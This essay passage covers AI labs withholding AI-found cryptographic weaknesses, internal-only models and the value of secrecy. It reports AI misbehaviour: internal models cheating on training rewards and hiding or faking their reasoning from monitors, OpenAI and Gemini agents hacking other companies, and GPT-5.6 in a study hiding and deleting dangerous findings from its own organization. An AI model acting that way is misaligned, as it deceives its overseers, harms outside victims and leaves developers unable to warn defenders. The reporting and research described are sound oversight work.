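Anthropic has lost nearly two months of research to the pause, according to one of the sources, who compared this with estimates that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only 90 days. The comparison is a little misleading because the pause applies to cryptographic research and does not stop American companies from improving their models. A Chinese developer with an equally capable model would also still have to use it for cryptographic research. The 90-day figure is one of several estimates, and the source who cited it seems to dislike the pause.

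Even so, the estimate bears on how long the secret can last. If American models could find these weaknesses by October, when Anthropic stopped, Chinese models might be able to by about January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own upgrades up to six months after that, and federal agencies have until 2030 or later. A lag of several years would give defenders much more time, but nobody has published evidence for one. The two companies acknowledged the problem when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

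### The argument over stopping research

Hardly anyone has publicly called for the companies to release the withheld methods now. The debate is mostly about whether the companies should keep looking for weaknesses, and who should decide.

The NSA did not respond to Reuters, so its reasons have come out only through unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a serious argument for a pause, because companies that stop at a theoretical weakness leave less to steal than companies that develop a practical attack. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies despite guards, censorship and limits on what each worker knew.

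In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and a special case. He said the government was right to claim the power to decide how companies conduct the work and "who sees what when". He did not say whether he thought the pause was wise.

The joint statement his company had issued the day before put more weight on continuing the research. It called testing by would-be attackers "best practice in cryptography" and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It did not mention a pause, but it cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies working closely with the NSA may have found it easier to quote her than to criticize the agency themselves.

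*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosure because defenders may need time to assess a weakness and prepare for it, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. But she thinks that modern cryptography is strong largely because people have openly attacked it for decades, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as declared in the article.

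Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters. He also objects to the NSA speaking for the government on the subject, since many cryptographers distrust the agency. He wants NIST to take that role and the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access if they spoke.

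The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, also opposes the rules. In ITIF's *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and government more exposed. He recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after leaks in 2013 revealed the NSA's role. The NSA would now be the first to learn of every important weakness, and could use that knowledge to warn defenders, or to read foreign messages for as long as the weakness stayed secret.

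Goldwasser's distinction is useful, but whether the companies should continue or stop depends on what they are testing. Defenders would probably learn little they need from further work on the older methods, since they already know they should replace them, and the work might produce an attack that someone could steal. The case for testing the post-quantum standards is stronger, because governments are asking the whole world to rely on them within a few years and the lattice papers showed that AI models can find ideas about them that experts had missed. Reuters' sources described a pause in AI-powered cryptography research without saying whether it covered such tests. If it does, the companies have stopped checking the new methods while organizations are hurrying to adopt them.

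### What remains undisclosed

As of 7 December, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or said how much weaker they are than people believed. They had not said whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, what an attack would cost, or which models made the discoveries. In April Anthropic published hashes of its secret reports on software flaws, so that people could later confirm what it had known and when. The December statement included nothing similar.

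The two companies found weaknesses separately, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, one company independently rediscovered the other's findings within months, and a third developer might soon do the same. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find.

The exact discovery dates are also secret. In July, Anthropic described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found, so it probably made its part of the December discovery after that. OpenAI has published nothing that would date its part.

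It is also unknown whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses. Soghoian considers this the underlying question, and only people with access to classified information can answer it. The agency employs many mathematicians, and British intelligence had public-key cryptography years before academics reinvented it. If the NSA did know, it left Americans relying on weak cryptography while it kept the advantage for itself.

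The companies have not said when or under what conditions they will publish their methods, and their joint statement does not tie publication even to the completion of their own upgrades in 2027. By contrast, when Anthropic withheld details of software flaws, it set a limit of 135 days after reporting each one, and the California scientists who withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 planned to release it once a treatment existed.

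## AI models used only inside the companies that made them

The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, and outsiders still don't know which ones they were. A developer can start using a model months before the public hears of it. Its staff can give the model research problems, have it write the company's software and use it to help build the next model. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not anyone else can use it. A model deployed internally can change how fast AI improves, and can break into another company's computers, while the public doesn't know what it can do.

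### Faster research at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its technical staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what that meant. The most straightforward reading is that Anthropic would value the AI's help as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one. If so, the essay's author would expect very powerful AI much sooner.

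METR staff later worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of that share.

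If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that, roughly tenfold according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

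Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain from internal models at about twelve. The two figures are close, but the staff were guessing, and Cotra accepts that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

The exact speed-up mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. The company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up that had not yet reached that level. METR also read a private version, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

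In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

### How far ahead the internal models are

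In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project essay against training AGI in secret, guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He gave no data for this. The figures in METR's report now allow a rough measurement of this delay for one company.

METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of AI ability into one score. A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but an index that links easy tests to hard ones can keep rising. Anthropic's version, AECI, includes the company's internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

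METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests.

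Part of this acceleration was invisible outside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The internal models' scores contradict that account, and they helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

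In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to calculate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton compared the best model that most employees could use with the best one available to the public. The average gap was about 5 points. Allowing for the weeks when Claude Fable 5 was offline raises it to 5.4, and a different adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

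Anthropic's models gained roughly 13.6 points a year up to February 2026. At that pace, a 5-point gain would take a little over four months, and at 1.9 times that pace, a little over two. Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic thought too good at hacking to release, was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend. A difference of 5 points on this scale can therefore separate a model Anthropic would sell to anyone from one it would not.

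Kokotajlo guessed how long a company takes to announce a capability, while Brinton compared what staff and customers could use. These two delays differed for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from AI Futures Project's notes blog. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, sooner than Kokotajlo's range, but the public could not use a model of that class until 9 June, fifteen weeks after the staff.

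Brinton's average covers seven months at one company, and the gap varied widely around it, widening when employees got a new model and narrowing when the public did. The average probably also understates the lead of the best-informed staff, because METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a small team may have had it earlier. Outsiders also cannot tell from an average gap on a general index whether an internal model has pulled far ahead in one field, such as breaking ciphers.

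AECI measures ability on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the results apply to more complex work. But developers can get more out of a model than their customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

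Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The index scores are the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish.

### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is the most detailed account so far of what employees think about the unreleased models. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would eventually solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training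 new models.

The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, for instance by getting around safety restrictions. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

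Outsiders can't check these claims, because the sources were anonymous and the article did not identify the models or describe particular tests. Employees who want their company to slow down also have a reason to stress the danger. But OpenAI told Axios on the record that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both companies had already reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents.

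The evidence that the unreleased models are capable is much better. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so published proofs give outsiders reliable evidence of what a company's secret model can do in mathematics, but almost none about whether the company can control it.

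The two companies also announced the mathematical proofs in full but kept the cryptographic methods secret, so the published results are a poor guide to what their models have found.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its staff had detected and contained the attack. The following week OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills internally, with some of their usual refusals switched off.

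The public therefore heard about the break-in from its victim before hearing from the company that caused it. In August METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. On 16 September OpenAI announced that it had found further breaches by its models. Two days later Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May, about four months earlier, according to a timeline in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

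Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack and was willing to announce it. But when a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it, so the public learns of it only if the company or one of its employees discloses it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often internal models cause trouble by counting the incidents they have heard about.

A model used inside a company can be less restricted than the public version as well as more capable. Customers usually get a model with safeguards that block dangerous requests, but developers sometimes turn these off internally, as OpenAI did for its hacking tests. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

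### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo worries mainly that so few people would be looking for problems. If a company hides its most advanced system even from most of its staff, a few dozen people will have to work out whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials will decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously.

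Kokotajlo distinguishes between faults that an AI system doesn't try to hide, which its developers have a good chance of finding and fixing, and faults that make the system try to hide them. A single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than the people checking it and has wide access to a company's computers. He thinks hurried development, with AI doing much of the work, would probably produce at least a few faults of this kind. He concludes that a secret project would most likely produce a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe.

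Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and decided the test was safe. He expects people in a secret AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists could apply known laws to their question, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI system will acquire in training.

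Kokotajlo's other objection is that even if the system worked as its makers intended, a tiny group would control it and could use it to gain unprecedented power over everyone else. He hopes they would share that power, but thinks they might be tempted to keep it, for example to avoid being put on trial for reckless decisions they had made.

He doesn't expect the White House to be much of a check. He thinks a company would tell the president about its project partly to protect itself. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut the project down, but one who was already involved would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each one might leak the secret.

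Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once a developer's models passed an agreed score, it would also have to:

- publish its best internal results on every capability it tracks;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally;
- publish a safety case, meaning a written argument that it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticize it openly without asking permission.

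He estimates that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the models. He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thinks companies and officials exaggerate this danger, because the Chinese government will probably find out through spying anyway.

These proposals differ a lot in how much they would reveal. A published score would show rivals roughly how far ahead the developer is, and a developer can publish a safety case without explaining how it built the model. Giving 10,000 people access to a model like Mythos Preview would be much riskier. Unauthorized users reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, even though only a few dozen organizations had official access. Monitoring would help, but a developer would have to be confident that it could spot one hacker among thousands of honest researchers.

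### METR on danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes a narrower argument that does not depend on AGI. It criticizes safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before its release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mostly endanger their customers, but a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before it goes on sale.

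Somebody might steal the model, or an employee might misuse it. The model might also act on goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. If staff have already been using the model for months, a test just before release is too late to prevent harm during that time. The July break-in is an example of harm during internal use, although OpenAI's models were being tested at the time.

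METR adds that the risk of theft begins as soon as the model exists. A company can withdraw a model from customers or tell staff to stop using it, but thieves could still take the stored copy. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before many employees start using it. METR compares this to dangerous pathogen research, where laboratories must take precautions long before there is a product to sell.

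METR also argues that people whom a company puts at risk deserve to know what it is doing to protect them. It accepts that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. A developer could delay announcing a dangerous capability, as researchers delay announcing a software flaw, but still tell the public what rules it follows in deciding when to train a more powerful model and how it guards the models it has.

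METR's approach is easier for a company to accept than Kokotajlo's plan, because a thief would gain little from knowing that a developer tests its models before giving them to staff. But it also relies more on the company, since a published rule helps the public only if the company follows it. For that reason, METR suggested independent scrutiny and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

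Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which developers could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. The public would then have roughly the same tools as the companies and could watch AI research speed up. Brinton thinks the rule would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China, but doesn't claim it would slow AI enough by itself.

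*Beware delaying public deployment* gives a safety reason for a similar rule. An AI system that does much of the work of building its successor can influence the successor's goals. If something is wrong with the first system, the developer may not discover it by testing the second, which may be good enough at deception to pass the tests. The dangerous step is therefore handing AI research to a system that few people have studied. The essay says the best policy would be to release models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

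Delaying public release would not prevent this danger if the company kept using the model to build more powerful ones, and would only leave outsiders further behind. The essay therefore tentatively recommends that developers not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. It suggests that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

Brinton's rule would be harder to apply than it sounds, because developers have to run an unreleased model to test its safety, and the results also help them build the next one. The rule would also reward a company for releasing a model early, because its own researchers could then use it. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in February 2026 between giving Mythos to everyone, including hackers, and keeping it out of its own AI research until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic could still have given access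 to companies fixing their software, since the rule would cover only research and development.

If the gap between internal and public models is worth only two to four months of progress, a developer that waited until release to use its own models would not be set back very far. But a company that waited alone would lose that time to its rivals. A rule requiring the wait would probably have to bind all the leading developers, and somebody would have to check which models each company's researchers were using.

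### The case for keeping dangerous models inside

The same essay presents the strongest reasons to keep a model inside the company, although its author mostly disagrees with them. Once a model is public, rivals can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up AI development overall and reduces the leader's advantage, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside of release. A developer can try to block customers from using a model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but then the public is less able to study what the model can do.

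Criminals and terrorists can also use a public model. The author thought the risk of a catastrophe from Mythos-level models was quite low, but agreed that when a model first poses a real risk of one, delaying its release probably makes people safer in the short term. Developers could even try to keep a large gap between internal and public models, so that the people defending hospitals and power stations always had better tools than attackers. The author thought this would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If a much stronger model then became public all at once, society would also be less prepared than if it had adjusted to a series of smaller improvements.

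Some people told Axios that the most advanced models might stay inside the companies permanently, with outsiders getting access through specific products for business, science or mathematics. That could protect the public from hostile customers while still letting a hospital benefit from a new drug or a mathematician from a proof. But the companies would hold a lasting advantage over everyone else, and only their employees could properly examine the models.

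Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. This is an important concession because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while its own staff used it. Keeping a model internal reduces the danger from customers and rivals, but it does nothing to stop the model from attacking other companies during a test, or an executive from misusing it, unless the developer also restricts what its own people and models can do.

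### Models that withhold dangerous findings

A developer might not know everything its own models have discovered. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what AI models do with a scientific result that could be dangerous. In their scenario, each model was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organization, and the report was the only message it could send. The researchers also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

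Each scenario had one main finding and two or three ordinary ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight possible main findings, five of them dual-use. One was a fast way to factor very large numbers, which would break RSA and much of today's other encryption. The researchers never called a finding dangerous or mentioned weapons, so the model had to recognize the danger from the finding alone.

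The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the episodes it also deleted the result without telling anyone. In one mathematics episode it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other three models rarely deleted anything and reported every deletion.

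Szilard also hid a dangerous idea, but he told the British government about his patent, whereas GPT-5.6 hid its findings from the organization it was working for. If a real model hid a factoring method this way, its developer would not know to warn banks or change its own encryption, and another company's model might find the method the next month.

The scenarios were invented, so the percentages don't show how often models hide discoveries in real research. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. And the researchers gave them few good options, because a model could warn someone only in a report that might reach the military. A developer could remove that problem by giving its models a secure way to report dangerous results to a few named people.

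## How long secrecy lasted and what it bought

A secret can last a long time without helping anyone. British intelligence hid its work on public-key cryptography for 27 years, but academics published the idea about six years in, and nobody has shown that the delay made people safer. A Microsoft-led team hid a weakness in DNA screening software for only about two years, and screening companies used the time to fix most of it.

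The table compares twelve cases in which people withheld something to prevent harm or keep a military advantage. It leaves out the Atomic Energy Commission's reports on radiation experiments, which officials hid largely to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

| Case | Secret | Hidden from | How long it held | How it ended | What defenders did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium papers, 1941 | Discovery of the element | Other governments, especially Germany's | About five years | The journal printed them after the war | No defence against the bomb existed; the Allies built one |
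| Atomic bomb, 1942 | The project and the design | The public, most of Congress, foreign governments | About three years for the public; Soviet spies knew early | The bombing of Hiroshima | No defence existed |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Howard Morland's account of the design | The public, foreign governments | About six months | A newspaper printed a hobbyist's own design | No defence existed |
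| Public-key cryptography, 1970 | The idea and two practical methods | Everyone outside intelligence agencies | Three to six years | Academics found the same methods | Nothing publicly known |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | A way to attack ciphers | Academics, foreign governments | About 16 years | Academics found it | IBM made DES resist it; other designers got no warning |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Experimental methods | The public | Seven and 14 weeks past the planned date | The advisory board changed its mind | Researchers paused experiments; officials set up no way to share the details |
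| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence | The public, other laboratories | About a year | Federal scientists released it | Tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | The public | Almost nine months | OpenAI released it | Researchers studied fake text but built no reliable detector |
| DNA screening, 2023 | Designs that the software missed | The public | About two years | The team published, with some data still restricted | Screening companies improved their software |
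| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model and most flaws it found | The public | Nine weeks for a model of its class | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards | Maintainers fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | The method | The public | One to two months after the designers heard | Anthropic published it | Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it |
| Internet cryptography, 2026 | Methods, dates, affected algorithms | The public, rival developers | Start unknown; still secret on 7 December | It has not ended | Companies and agencies sped up their move to new encryption |

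Independent rediscovery ended the secrecy around both cryptographic techniques and made the hydrogen bomb injunction pointless. In most of the other cases, the people keeping the secret, or a government, decided to end the secrecy, so the durations in those cases may understate how long the secrets could have held.

### A simple model

Let R be the time from the discovery of a result until rivals or attackers also have it despite secrecy, through rediscovery, theft or a leak. Let D be the time from that discovery until defenders have protected themselves, including any delay before the developer tells them.

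Withholding the method protects everyone if R is longer than D, but only the users who finish before attackers catch up if R is shorter. If no fix exists, or nobody tells the defenders to make one, D is effectively infinite and secrecy only delays the harm. The delay can still be useful, for instance if it gives diplomats time to persuade a country not to build a bomb.

Publishing the method would reduce R to the time attackers need to understand and apply it. It might also reduce D, because defenders would know exactly what to fix. A developer therefore has to compare R with D twice, once assuming the method is public and once assuming it stays secret. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) applies a similar test to the rewards browser makers pay for reports of flaws. A report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw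 before the company's own experts could find and patch it.

In the DNA case, the defenders were a fairly small group of companies that heard early and could update their software. Anthropic also told defenders early about Mythos Preview, but D was much longer than nine weeks, since maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the reported flaws by November. Differential cryptanalysis had a very long R, but this didn't help cipher designers who never heard about the problem.

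### An illustration with the December 2026 figures

There are too few public figures on the latest cryptographic weaknesses for a forecast, but enough for an illustration. The real discovery dates are secret, so suppose the American companies made their discoveries on 1 October 2026 and that R is 90 days, the lag between Chinese and American models that one of Reuters' sources cited. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so D for them is about nine months. Other users will take longer. Otto reports that Google had set itself a target of 2029, and many federal systems have until 2030. The last column below assumes a user who finishes at the end of 2030.

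| R | Rivals have the result | Companies exposed for | Slower users exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | End of December 2026 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 180 days | End of March 2027 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 9 months | End of June 2027 | No time | 3 years 6 months |
| 12 months | End of September 2027 | No time | 3 years 3 months |

Doubling R from 90 to 180 days halves the companies' exposure but cuts the slower users' exposure by only about 6 per cent. Covering those users completely would require an R about seventeen times the 90-day estimate.

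Other estimates of the lag are longer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at three to twelve months in a report covered in Chinese by Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The two companies would finish six months too late if the lag were three months, and three months early if it were twelve. The difference hardly matters for a water company that replaces its equipment once a decade.

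The calculation is probably too pessimistic in treating users as exposed as soon as a rival has the result. According to VandeHei, the American companies had not cracked encryption and thought they would need a lot of computing power to do it. A rival would face the same remaining work. A lag in general ability also only roughly approximates R, because a developer with an equally good model still has to apply it to the right problem. But a spy could make R much shorter than any of these figures.

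Averages also don't reflect the benefit of protecting the most important systems first. Both companies plan to finish their critical systems early, so even a 90-day window could protect some of them. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells encryption management, told Otto that the move would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff. If he is right, some of the systems that most need protection will be among the last to get it.

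Messages that somebody has already recorded are a harder problem, because upgrading doesn't protect them. If a message must stay secret for ten years and its sender upgrades in nine months, R has to exceed ten years and nine months to protect every message sent before the upgrade, and the public estimates are all far shorter.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The model treats R and D as given. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, governance researchers then at Oxford, set out what determines them. They consider only whether publishing research makes deliberate misuse more or less harmful, and leave the other benefits of publication to be weighed separately.

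Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge in a paper even if it weren't published, and whether they could use it. A paper matters little to an attacker who would have made the discovery alone or who can't understand it. It matters most to attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it, a group they place in a "Goldilocks zone".

Releasing a scientific insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, while releasing a finished model helps people who could never have afforded to train one. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model, to show that an attacker could easily do the same. OpenAI's delay therefore could not stop a competent team, though it could still have stopped a spammer who knew how to run a model but not how to build one.

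To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people would work on a solution after hearing of it, whether a good solution is possible, and how hard it would be to spread. For software flaws, the answers favor publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less.

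Publishing dangerous biology research often does little to help defenders, because scientists can't always make a vaccine or treatment. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbour build a bomb shelter. Physical locks are an intermediate case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

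Shevlane and Dafoe do not analyse mathematical weaknesses, but applying their questions to one gives a mixed answer. People can find and use such a weakness much as they would a software flaw, because another mathematician can reach the same result without a laboratory or rare materials. But it is harder to repair, because every user has to switch to another method. That is a good reason to withhold an attack on a cipher for longer than most software flaws if the cipher is still in use, provided that people are replacing it.

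Cryptographers try to avoid depending on this kind of secrecy. Hall and colleagues trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the whole design. When a company finds an attack on a cipher and hides it, the cipher's users are safe only as long as nobody else finds the attack. Secrecy can protect them while they switch to a new cipher, but it protects them poorly if they don't switch.

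Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible when a few developers hold a result and can agree to keep quiet, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. It works less well if one group refuses, as Joliot did in 1939, because the others' silence then protects hardly anyone.

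### How often people find the same thing twice

Most of the evidence on rediscovery concerns software flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only when two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat reports came within a month of the first.

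Earlier studies found lower rates of rediscovery, between 1 and 9 per cent. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment of Cambridge University, found that Microsoft had credited more than one discoverer for just under 8 per cent of the flaws he studied. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, found rediscovery rare enough that stockpiling flaws might be reasonable. A critique published by the security company Flashpoint objects that RAND used a closed data set that nobody else could check.

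Even a low rate of rediscovery matters to someone who keeps many secrets. If each flaw has a 12.7 per cent chance of rediscovery, independent of the others, there is a 93 per cent chance that somebody else will find at least one of twenty. A developer with thousands of unrepaired flaws therefore cannot rely on all of them staying hidden, although it might be reasonable to bet on any single one.

These rates probably understate the danger R poses to a long-lasting secret. Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so the count leaves out the most worrying discoveries. Reports also tend to stop after a company fixes a flaw, which may be one reason so many repeat reports came in the first month. But researchers search browsers and phones unusually hard, often for money, and a flaw in an obscure program might stay hidden for far longer. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for a little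 over two years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

The evidence on mathematical results consists only of examples. Academics took years to match the two secret cryptographic techniques in the table, but in 2026 matching results came much sooner. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route from Anthropic's. That summer, two groups using AI solved the same open problem in quantum encryption. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, a doctoral student received a draft of one proof the same afternoon he heard about the other in a meeting.

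The HAWK case shows that R has to measure the time until somebody can break the same target by any method, which may be much shorter than the time until somebody repeats the withheld work. If HAWK had had users, hiding one attack would not have protected them from a team with a different one. Both attacks came early enough to do good. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard.

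### Announcing that a secret exists

Disclosing that an advance exists reduces D by giving defenders a reason to start, but it may also reduce R by showing rivals that a search is worthwhile. It helps when it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers.

This comparison favours warning people when R is already short. If rivals would have the result in 90 days anyway, a hint can shorten secrecy by at most 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, a gain of well over a year. A hint would shorten secrecy more if rivals had no plans to look for the result. Differential cryptanalysis might have stayed secret for much less than sixteen years if IBM had announced in 1974 that it knew a powerful new attack and would not describe it.

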